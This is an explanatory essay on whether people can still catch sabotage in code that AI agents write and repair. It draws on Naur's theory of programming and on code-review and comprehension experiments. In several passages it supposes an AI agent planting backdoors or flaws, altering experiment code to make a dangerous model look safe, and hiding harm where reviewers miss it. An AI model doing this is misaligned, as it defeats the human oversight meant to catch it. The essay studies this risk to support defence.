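# Human understanding of AI-maintained code and the detection of sabotage

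## What it means to understand a program

Program comprehension means working out what a program does and why, well enough to change it or judge a change someone else proposes. This takes effort because a program is a long text in a formal language, sometimes hundreds of thousands of lines, and one line can depend on others far away. Someone who has worked on a program for a while has a mental model of how its parts fit together and how it behaves when it runs.

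Until recently, programmers gained much of that understanding by writing the code. Large companies now get much of their new software from coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and repair code over many steps with little human input. This affects security because the people responsible for a program may no longer know it well enough to notice when a person or an AI system has put something harmful into it.

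### How a change enters a codebase

A program's codebase is the full set of its source files. On most projects of any size, developers don't edit the shared copy directly. A developer edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the edit into the shared version. The pull request shows which lines were removed and which lines replace them, with a short description of the purpose. Automated tests, which are small programs, then run the software on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with the expected answers. For example, a test for an online shop might check that a 10% discount on a 50-euro order leaves 45 euros to pay. If a test fails, the developer has to try again. If they all pass, the change goes to code review, in which someone other than the developer reads it, asks about anything unclear, and approves it or sends it back. Once the change is approved,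 a maintainer, who is responsible for deciding which changes enter the software, merges it into the shared codebase, and users get it with the next release.

A reviewer can question things that the tests don't cover, because a test checks only what its author thought to check. For example, a reviewer can ask why an edit to the discount rules also changes the login page's code.

When a developer uses a coding agent, the steps stay the same but people do less in each. The developer describes a feature in plain language. The agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It can then open the pull request, write the description, and add new tests for its own code. When the software fails some weeks later, the developer can hand the error report to an agent, which looks for the cause and proposes a repair. Nobody then has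 to refresh their understanding of the program, as a human author would when coming back to fix the fault.

Agents are already good at repairing code. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports results from CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of finding and fixing security flaws. When researchers pointed out the flaw, the strongest agents fixed it about 80% of the time. When the agents also had to find the flaw, they succeeded much less often, though the newest models reached about 60%. A fix counted if it removed the flaw and the project's functionality tests still passed. This is a sensible way to score an agent, but it doesn't test whether any person could explain the fix.

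Review is then the step at which a person is most likely to read the code at all, and it is under strain. As Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes it, a team at Google's Office of the CTO found that its bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported similar complaints from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. (CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and overloaded reviewers are good for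 its business.)

### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

To judge a change properly, a reviewer has to understand the program. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do a certain thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can tell which part of the world each part of the text deals with, why that part is the way it is, and how a new demand would best fit in. The theory therefore includes the reasons for the code as well as a mental model of how it behaves.

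Naur's main evidence was a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A supplied the full annotated text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major cases its members proposed additions that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the compiler already had facilities for the purpose and the documentation discussed them at length. Group A's members spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

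His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help. The groups that ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers solved easily.

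Naur argued that programmers cannot write the theory down because changing a program well requires seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. New programmers therefore have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it. Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The problem becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

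Two anecdotes are too little evidence to conclude that this is impossible, and Naur himself allowed that a new team could, with some effort, build a theory around an old program's text, though perhaps a different theory from the original. A different theory may well be good enough for catching sabotage, because a reviewer can notice that a piece of code serves no purpose they can explain without recovering what the original programmers thought.

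Naur's compiler story is more directly relevant to code review than he made explicit. Group A was in effect reviewing group B's proposals, and its members caught the bad ones because they knew the design. But group B was honest and its mistakes were clumsy, so we don't know how well group A would have done against a bad change that someone had carefully fitted to the design.

Naur also assumed that only human beings can hold a theory. This now looks doubtful, because an agent that explains a codebase, answers questions about it and extends it sensibly passes at least the outward part of Ryle's test. Even if an agent has the theory, people who lack it have to rely on the agent's account of its own work to detect sabotage, and that account is unreliable when the agent is the source of the harm.

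### Cognitive debt

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in design or code that make later work slower and more expensive. Cognitive debt, or comprehension debt, is the gap between how well a person or team understands their software and how well their work requires them to understand it. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, distinguished the two by placing technical debt in the code and cognitive debt in the developers' minds. Cognitive debt can therefore grow even when an agent writes clear code, if nobody takes the trouble to understand it.

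Storey, who draws on Naur, describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Storey attributes this to the pace of the work and does not single out AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) links a similar loss of understanding to AI, based on his own experience. He had been prompting AI to write whole features and not reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects. Each new feature became harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

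The definition measures understanding against what the work requires, so the same ignorance can be harmless in one case and serious in another. Nobody needs to understand a script that renames holiday photographs. The two stories are about people who had trouble changing their software, but guarding software is a different job. A team might know enough to keep adding features but far too little to recognise a hostile change.

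### Accidents and sabotage

If a program's login code wrongly rejects passwords that contain an accented letter, it has an ordinary bug, which is of no use to an attacker. If it allows unlimited password guesses, it has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. If its author made it accept an extra, secret password, it has a backdoor, which is hidden code that someone placed on purpose to give access or control later.

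Sabotage is deliberate harm to software or research by someone trusted to work on it, whether a person or an AI. Planting the secret password is sabotage if a developer on the project does it, but not if an outsider breaks in to do it, even though the backdoor is just as bad. Sabotage doesn't have to give anyone access. For example, an agent sabotages research if it alters an experiment's code to make a dangerous AI model look safe.

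A saboteur can also leave out the limit on password guesses, and the resulting code is identical to code with an honest oversight. A reviewer who finds the flaw therefore can't tell from the code whether it was intentional. The repair is the same either way, but after sabotage the team also has to search everything else the same author worked on.

Deliberate harm is harder to notice than accidental harm because the saboteur chooses where to put it and what it looks like. Many accidental bugs make something fail, and users complain. A saboteur can make the change look like routine work and leave the program's normal behaviour alone, so nobody has a reason to complain.

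Tests are weak against this kind of backdoor. The usual tests of a login check confirm that the right password works and that a few wrong ones do not, and the version with the backdoor passes them all. Random guessing would almost never find the secret password. If it has 20 characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, there are 36^20 possibilities, about 1.3 × 10^31, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 420 trillion years to try them all. A person reading the code could find the backdoor in seconds by asking what the extra comparison is for. The reader would be asking for a justification, which Naur thought only someone who held the theory of the program could supply or assess, and a careful saboteur will have a plausible one ready.

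### How much code AI now writes

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by…* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in the spring of 2026, with human developers reviewing the output. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* puts Snap's share at 65% or more. It also cites internal documents in which Meta set a target for some teams to have 65% of engineers using AI to write over three quarters of the code they commit in the first half of 2026. These numbers are hard to compare because Google has not explained whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. Google's figure also covers only new code, which is a fraction of everything the company runs.

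AI companies also use agents on the software that produces AI. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic estimates that its model leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

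Google makes a more modest claim about its own AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, but is automating some components of the work while "humans remain involved". That involvement is only partly reassuring, because a person can steer an agent without reading its code. Willison was steering throughout the projects he lost track of.

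### Four separate claims

The worry that AI-maintained software leaves room for unnoticed sabotage rests on four claims:

1. AI writes and repairs a large and growing share of software.
2. People understand code less well when AI writes and repairs it.
3. People who understand code less well notice less of the sabotage in it.
4. No other safeguard makes up for what they miss.

Each could be false while the others hold, and evidence for one does little for the next. Google's 75% has no bearing on whether Google's engineers understand their code. Confidence also drains away along the chain. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, would put the whole worry at about 41%. (Those are numbers for illustration; nobody has measured them.)

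AI may have written only a small share of the code in the most sensitive systems. A company may have agents write most of its new code while those systems still run on old code that people wrote and rarely change.

Developers could continue to understand their programs even where agents write nearly all the code. An agent can explain confusing code at any time, even after the person who wrote it has left, and developers could use the time they save to read code. Human understanding was often limited before agents were used, since plenty of software was already dead by Naur's standard. However, only 26% of respondents in the survey that Kerner reported were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey measured confidence, and people both overestimate and underestimate their own comprehension.

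Losing understanding of a program might reduce the detection of sabotage only slightly, because reviewers may never have caught much of it. If an expert who knows the program well misses nearly every careful backdoor, someone who barely knows it cannot do much worse. People also pick up clues from outside the code, such as a contributor's odd behavior.

Other safeguards might catch what people miss. Scanners look for known patterns of flaws, a second AI system can review the work of the first, and a mathematical proof can rule out certain faults. How much each of these adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the people and agents it backs up. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Such a review may well catch accidental mistakes, but it offers no protection against an agent that planted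 a flaw on purpose.

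## Do reviewers notice security flaws in code written by people?

Two experiments published in 2021 and 2022 provide the clearest evidence of how well reviewers noticed security flaws before coding agents wrote much software.

### Two missing checks

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited developers online and kept 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java code that added a feature for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had written the change themselves, so no participant knew the surrounding program, but everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw was on the screen. The researchers told participants only that the study was about improving code review and did not mention security.

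The flaw was improper input validation, meaning that a program acts on outside data without checking that it is safe. Each participant got one of two versions at random. In the first, the program looked up an employee by pasting the ID the user typed directly into a database command. This is a standard textbook example of code that allows SQL injection (SQL is the language of such commands), in which someone types part of a command instead of an ID and the database runs it. In the second, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. For instance, if a program subtracts the days off an employee requests from the days they have left, a request for minus five days adds five.

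Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 given code with the unchecked number, 14 (21%) found it, so the success rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but this is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52).

Carelessness doesn't explain the low figure. The researchers had also put an ordinary bug into the change to check that people were making an effort, and 37 of the 66 reviewers whose code contained the unchecked number found that bug, so most of them were reading closely enough to catch a mistake in the logic. The two security flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, but SQL injection looks familiar, and people who found it often explained that it was common and easy to notice. To spot the unchecked number, a reviewer had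 to work out what a dishonest user might type.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did. That left 60 people, or 41% of all participants, who never found the flaw, even after being told there was one. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

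No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 late successes might have come from rereading alone. Rereading probably explains little, though, because nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it the second time, although by then they were looking for something else.

### Asking reviewers to look for security

Reviewers at work have no guarantee that there is a flaw to find. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested a weaker hint. Before the review, some of the 150 participants were told that the researchers were interested in security issues and were given a definition of a vulnerability. The participants reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, again written for the experiment.

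This change had two flaws. After a certain database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first was told nothing about security, and the second got the security instruction. The third got the instruction and a 22-item checklist adapted from one by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The fourth got the instruction and a seven-item checklist tailored to this code change. Both checklists included items that pointed towards the two flaws.

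| What reviewers received | Number of reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Without the instruction, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one flaw, and nobody found both. In the other three groups combined, 84 of 117 (72%) found at least one. The success rate tripled, which is a large effect for so little effort. The "eight times" that Braz and colleagues report is again a ratio of odds.

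The instruction contained no information about passwords or MD5, and random assignment should have given the groups about the same knowledge. So for each flaw, about four in ten reviewers could find it but did so only when asked to look for security problems. Many others missed the flaws even when asked, and more than half of the instructed reviewers overlooked the logged password.

The checklists had no statistically significant benefit. The groups were too small to rule out a modest one, and reviewers with the tailored list scored slightly higher on MD5. But the test was about as favourable to a checklist as it could be, since the people who wrote the list knew what the flaws were. A reminder to check something doesn't help a reviewer who is wrong about what is safe. One reviewer who had a checklist item about the scrambling method still approved MD5, explaining that "I estimated during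 the review that it was a good choice".

Every participant in both experiments reviewed code with a flaw in it, so the experiments didn't measure how often an instructed reviewer would report a security flaw in harmless code. A reviewer who objected to everything would do well in these experiments but would disrupt real work by objecting to harmless code.

### Why reviewers do not look

The effect of the instruction suggests that reviewers usually aren't thinking about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. When first asked an open question about what they focus on in a review, only 9 of the 182 mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. Once vulnerabilities had come up in the survey, 111 said they always consider security. Both answers may be sincere,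 since people can think security is important without having it in mind, but the first is probably a better guide to what they usually do.

Part of the reason is that developers assume someone else has dealt with security. Seven of the ten interviewees thought it belonged to another team or another part of the system. A developer who worked on the user interface thought it was more a matter for those who handle the data, while one who handled the data said they lacked the expertise to check the interface. Two others worried little because their code was for internal use. If everyone on a project reasons like this, several people can work on or review a change without anyone checking it for security.

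Employers don't do much to correct this. In the survey, 69% of respondents said their company or project made developers responsible for security in review, but only 24% felt it gave them any recognition for the work. Only 12% said security experts reviewed their changes.

Respondents most often named a lack of security knowledge or training as the obstacle, and nine times they mentioned not knowing the codebase well enough. One said that finding vulnerabilities often takes a deep understanding of the code, which is "not really required of code reviewers". So even before AI agents, some reviewers approved changes to programs they only partly understood, and their employers accepted this.

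### Reviews on real projects

Records from real projects are consistent with this, though harder to interpret. For *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), Yu, Fu and colleagues collected 432,585 review comments from four projects belonging to OpenStack, which makes software for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They searched the comments for security-related words, read the 20,995 that matched, and found 614 that identified a security defect, or about one comment in 700. The search will have missed some, and nobody knows how many flaws the code contained, so the share that reviewers caught can't be calculated from these numbers. An overview of earlier work in *SeRe* (2026) gives a figure of 1% for Chromium, the project behind Google's browser.

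Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, a Google-led operating system. The two groups were gathered separately, so their sizes don't show what share of flaws reviewers catch overall, but the differences between types of flaw are more informative. Reviewers missed 72 of the 81 cases of improper input validation, the subject of the 2021 experiment, but caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the missed flaws came from a list of security bugs that someone later reported, and a dangerous function that never caused trouble might not get onto such a list. In general, reviewers caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines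 and missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the program.

Adding reviewers seems to help less than one would expect. If each reviewer independently had a 21% chance of spotting a flaw, the rate for the unchecked number, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of five reviewers saw it. But Paul and colleagues found no significant link between the number of reviewers and detection, and *SeRe* reports that a study of 3,126 open-source projects found the number had little impact. Reviewers may tend to miss the same things for the same reasons. Riskier changes may also attract more reviewers, which would hide a real benefit.

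### From ordinary flaws to sabotage

None of these researchers set out to study sabotage. Their flaws were of well-known types, and in the experiments nobody had tried to hide them. A saboteur would try to hide a flaw, which should make it harder to detect. The 2021 experiment gives some idea of how much harder, since success fell from 65% to 21% when the flaw looked unfamiliar, even though it wasn't disguised. However, the flaws in both versions of that experiment were missing checks, and missing code is hard to notice. Sabotage that adds code, such as a backdoor with a secret password, might therefore be easier to spot than the unchecked number was.

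The participants' ignorance of the codebase works in the other direction, because a maintainer who knows a program well should notice things that a stranger would not, as the original compiler team did in Naur's story. The experiments could hardly have shown this, because the researchers had made the changes self-contained, so knowing the rest of the program would have helped little. In the Chromium OS records, however, reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it. Reviewers with more reviewing experience in general were less likely to catch flaws, which Paul and colleagues suspect may be due to fatigue or hurried reviews. The finding about earlier reviews gives some support to the claim that people who understand a program less also notice less of the harm in it, but it's only a correlation, and having reviewed a file before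 is a rough measure of understanding it.

Reviewers on Chromium OS were also slightly better at detecting security flaws when they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work, possibly because each had learned what mistakes the other tends to make. That knowledge helps with honest mistakes but may not help when a colleague plants a flaw on purpose, and trust built up over many reviews could make the reviewer less suspicious.

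Real changes are also often larger than the single-page changes in the experiments. On Chromium OS, the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers would miss a flaw. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that each extra file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60% if that rate held throughout. But the same paper finds that files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, so comments are a poor measure of protection. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites an earlier finding that reviewers are more likely to spot bugs in the files they inspect first. Both the size of a change and the order of its files should make reviewers miss more flaws in practice than the experiments suggest.

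The effect of the artificial setting is harder to judge. The participants were volunteers rewarded with a five-dollar donation to charity, and people may be more careful with software they will have to answer for. They also had no other changes waiting for review. The rarity of sabotage probably matters more. Every participant reviewed code that contained a flaw, whereas a maintainer might read thousands of changes over a career and never encounter a planted one. A security instruction worked well for a single review, but neither experiment tested whether it still works after ninety-nine reviews with nothing to find.

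The detection rate for a careful saboteur's work is probably closer to the 3% and 21% found among uninstructed reviewers than to 65%, though no one can derive a rate for sabotage from experiments that contained none. The loss of comprehension would also affect some kinds of detection much more than others. A reviewer can object to MD5 in an unfamiliar program using general security knowledge. To notice that a change lets the wrong people read customer records, they have to know who is supposed to read them, which depends on the particular program. Reviewers on Chromium OS already did badly with access control flaws, missing 58 of the 66 that Paul and colleagues collected.

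## Experiments on how well developers understand code an AI wrote for them

The reviewers in the 2021 and 2022 experiments judged code that other people had written. Developers who use AI request the code and are responsible for it, but they may never have learned how it works. Six research groups have tested what such developers know about the code afterwards. Five asked them questions about it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in the code and counted how many the developers found, which comes closest to testing whether they would notice harmful code.

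### Searching for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 people, a mix of students, university staff and professional developers who all knew at least basic Java. Every participant worked under every condition (a crossover design), so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions, and a few strong programmers couldn't skew the results towards one condition.

There were three tasks, and each required a single method, which is a named block of code that does one job. One method removed the line break at the end of a text, one turned percentages into grades, and one calculated invoices. Each participant programmed one task by hand, programmed another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition. Each session ran as follows:

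1. The participant read a task description. Only when they felt ready to start did they learn whether they would work by hand, use the chatbot or skip the task.
2. They wrote the two programs. The experimenter ran tests on each one and sent it back if it failed.
3. They rated how well they understood each program.
4. The experimenter put mutations into the code by hand. A mutation is a small error that researchers insert into working code to see whether people or tests notice it. The two programs that the participant had produced got four each. A ready-made solution to the skipped task, which the participant had never seen, contained five, so that nobody could stop at an expected number.
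5. The participant marked every error they could find, with the task description in view but no other help.

The researchers had said that the study was about code quality, efficiency and working with AI, so participants had no reason to memorise their code.

An off-by-one mutation adds one to a number or subtracts one from it. Suppose the grade calculator gives the top grade to anyone with at least 90%, and the mutation changes the 90 to 91. The program still runs, and students with 85% or 95% still get the right grade, but a student with exactly 90% now gets a lower one. A reader can catch this by remembering the original number or by checking the code against the description. Other mutations reversed a condition, replaced a plus with a minus, or made the program check a later case even when an earlier one had already applied.

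| | Written by hand | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations to find | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average share found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants found 11% more mutations in the code they had written by hand than in the code they had produced with the chatbot, and took 20% less time. The gap looks larger when measured by the mutations they missed, which is what matters for sabotage. They missed 16 of 140 in their own code and 28 of 140 in the chatbot's.

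Oertel and colleagues tested for significance using seconds per mutation, which combines speed and success. All three differences between conditions were statistically significant, but the one between hand-written and chatbot code was only just so (p = 0.043). People needed an estimated 22% less time per mutation in their own code than in the chatbot's, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38% less. The researchers didn't test the share of mutations found on its own, so chance may account for part of the difference in that share. The experimenter also placed the mutations by hand while running the session, and presumably knew which program was which.

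The evidence on unseen code is much firmer. People needed about half as long per mutation in code they had produced with the chatbot as in code that was new to them (p < 0.001). Prompting the chatbot, judging its answers and getting the result through the tests had evidently taught them something. For two of the three tasks the unseen solution was also AI-generated, so the difference can't be put down to AI code being hard to read. (One participant found the unseen code easier than the chatbot's and explained that human-written code is usually clearer. An AI had written both.)

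A maintainer who receives a finished pull request from a coding agent took no part in producing the code, so their situation may be closer to the unseen condition than to the chatbot condition. Participants in the unseen condition missed a third of the mutations, though they searched for twice as long as they did in their own code. They also raised more false alarms.

### Memory and understanding

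Participants may have done better with their own code because they understood it better or simply because they remembered what it looked like. For each mutation participants marked, the researchers asked whether they had remembered the original code. On average, participants said they had for 59% of the mutations they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. Excluding these mutations, they found about 76% of the remaining ones in their own code and about 72% in the chatbot's. This calculation is rough because the mutations people remembered may also have been the easy ones, but it suggests that memory accounts for most of the gap.

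Remembering the text is less useful in ordinary code review, where the pull request shows that the limit used to be 90. The reviewer has to know whether 91 is wrong, and remembering why the limit was 90 helps with that.

The mutations also came after the participant had accepted a working program. If the chatbot had written 91 from the start, the participant would have had no correct version to remember. The results are therefore better evidence about tampering with code that a developer already knows than about a flaw in an AI's first draft.

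Participants took an average of 14 and a half minutes to program with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes without it, while the search for mutations took only 30 seconds longer with it. They don't seem to have spent the saved time on checking. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." In the screen recordings, about as many people ran the program or its tests with the chatbot as without it.

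### Questions about code the developer has just produced

A gap caused only by memory should disappear when people can look at the code while they answer. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues ran a larger crossover experiment with 69 people, 14 of them professional developers. Each participant did one task with any AI tools they liked and a different task without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. Half used AI first. After each task, an OpenAI model wrote questions about the participant's code, such as where the program checks that a number is within the allowed range, or why the participant had chosen a certain method. The researchers removed trivial or nonsensical questions. While answering, participants could reread their code but not consult an AI.

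The median participant answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after using AI and 100% after working without it. After Martin-Lopez and colleagues accounted for differences between people and tasks, using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range of one to eleven. Participants could see the code while answering, so memory can't fully explain this. They also switched between files and questions more often after using AI, which suggests they had more to look up. The AI-assisted programs were usually longer and more complete, but the researchers took length into account.

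The loss of understanding was greatest on the task where AI helped most, which was writing tests for an existing program. Master's students who did this task with AI completed 90% of the work on average and answered 55% of the questions correctly, while those without AI completed 46% and answered 93%. Only 12 students did the task, and different students did it with and without AI, so chance differences between them could easily have changed these figures. Among the bachelor's students, AI made almost no difference to the answers (82% against 85%), possibly because their tasks left them few choices to explain.

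A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot does, so one would expect a larger loss of understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be quizzed afterwards.

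The agent users finished more of the task in less time, but scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code. The averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than almost four in five agent users. Some questions tested recognition, for instance by asking which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's program. Others showed a snippet and asked what it was for, or how a particular change to it would affect the website's behavior. Agent users did worse on every type except the questions about changes. With the code in front of them, they could apparently work out the effect of a given change about as well as the chatbot users.

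Balepur and colleagues then gave all the students 20 minutes to extend their websites, this time with only the chatbot to help. The agent users started from better code but did only slightly better. Among students whose first versions were equally complete, those who had used the agent did worse. An employer couldn't have predicted this from the first versions alone, because novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as that of students with stronger backgrounds, even though they understood less of it.

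### Understanding the program around a change

Developers usually change existing programs, and to judge a change they need to know the rest of the program. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a sports website with about 3,800 lines of code, one without AI and then one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions in the programmer's editor. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their scores on questions about the codebase were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

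All the students worked without Copilot first, so they had at least half an hour's experience of the program when they began the second feature. That should have raised their second score. Using Copilot may have cancelled the gain, or the students may have been tired. With 15 people, only a large effect would have been detectable. The first score was also low, since students earned only about half the points after half an hour of programming by hand in an unfamiliar codebase.

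*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a still larger program, an online shop with nearly 250 files. The researchers asked 21 students to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could not. Afterwards, the students sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.59 for the group with ChatGPT and 0.62 for the group without it.

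The groups were too small to show that AI makes no difference to comprehension, although some readers take the result that way. The result is compatible with AI lowering the average by about 0.25 or raising it by about 0.2, according to a rough calculation from the spread of the scores. Other readers emphasise a much bigger contrast in the same paper. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted the students into three types by how they worked. The eight "AI-steered" students, who could not reliably understand the system or plan the change on their own, averaged 0.36. The ten who understood and planned for themselves but needed help writing the code averaged 0.76, and the three who could do everything themselves averaged 0.73.

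That contrast isn't evidence that AI damages understanding. The researchers used the students' sketches and quiz answers to assign them to types, so the AI-steered group was bound to score low. Three of its eight members had been in the group without ChatGPT, so AI can't have harmed their understanding of the program while they worked on it. They may have lost skills, or never gained them, through earlier reliance on AI, but the experiment could not test this. The researchers present the types as descriptive and make no causal claim.

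### Learning the skills that checking requires

A reviewer also needs skills that carry over from one program to another. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how AI affects people who are still learning such skills. Their 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for asynchronous programs, which do other work while waiting for something such as a reply from a website. The participants had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the right answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had known from the start that there would be one.

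According to Anthropic, which published a summary of the research, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). They also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. (Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.)

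Participants without AI had made more mistakes, including mistakes about the ideas that the quiz covered, and the researchers suspect that they learned to debug by correcting them. Five participants in the mutation experiment similarly said that the errors they had made while programming showed them where to look later. Developers don't get that experience when an assistant gets everything right the first time.

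Debugging is the skill closest to detecting sabotage, so the result is worrying for teams whose junior developers learn with AI. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose anything by using AI. Shen and Tamkin tested people on Trio, a tool that was new to them, minutes after they had first used it. Someone who already knows Trio would miss much less learning by using AI.

### Who kept their understanding

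The averages combine very different scores from people who used the same assistant. Anthropic describes six ways the engineers with AI worked, based on recordings of their screens. Twelve people handed the AI most of the coding or debugging, and those groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations along with the code or afterwards, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI.

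The four people who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors had the lowest scores and were also the slowest. The highest average, 86%, came from two people who questioned the AI about its code until they understood it. Like those who delegated everything, they had the AI write the code first. Two people are too few to prove that this approach works, but they show that someone can let an AI write the code and still learn how it works.

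In the other experiments, participants who actively checked the code also tended to understand it better. In the study with Copilot, Qiao and colleagues divided the students at the median comprehension score. The upper half reviewed the code after adding to it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, three times as much as the upper half. Checking what has gone into the program seems to help understanding more than reading an explanation does.

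Oertel and colleagues measured reliance by the share of lines in the final program that came from the chatbot. They used the share of words that people copied from the task description into their prompts as a sign of disengagement. People who scored high on either measure took longer per mutation, and those who scored high on both were slower still. People who considered themselves skilled at coding with AI were also slower, so practice with such tools doesn't seem to prevent the slowdown. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only 35 people.

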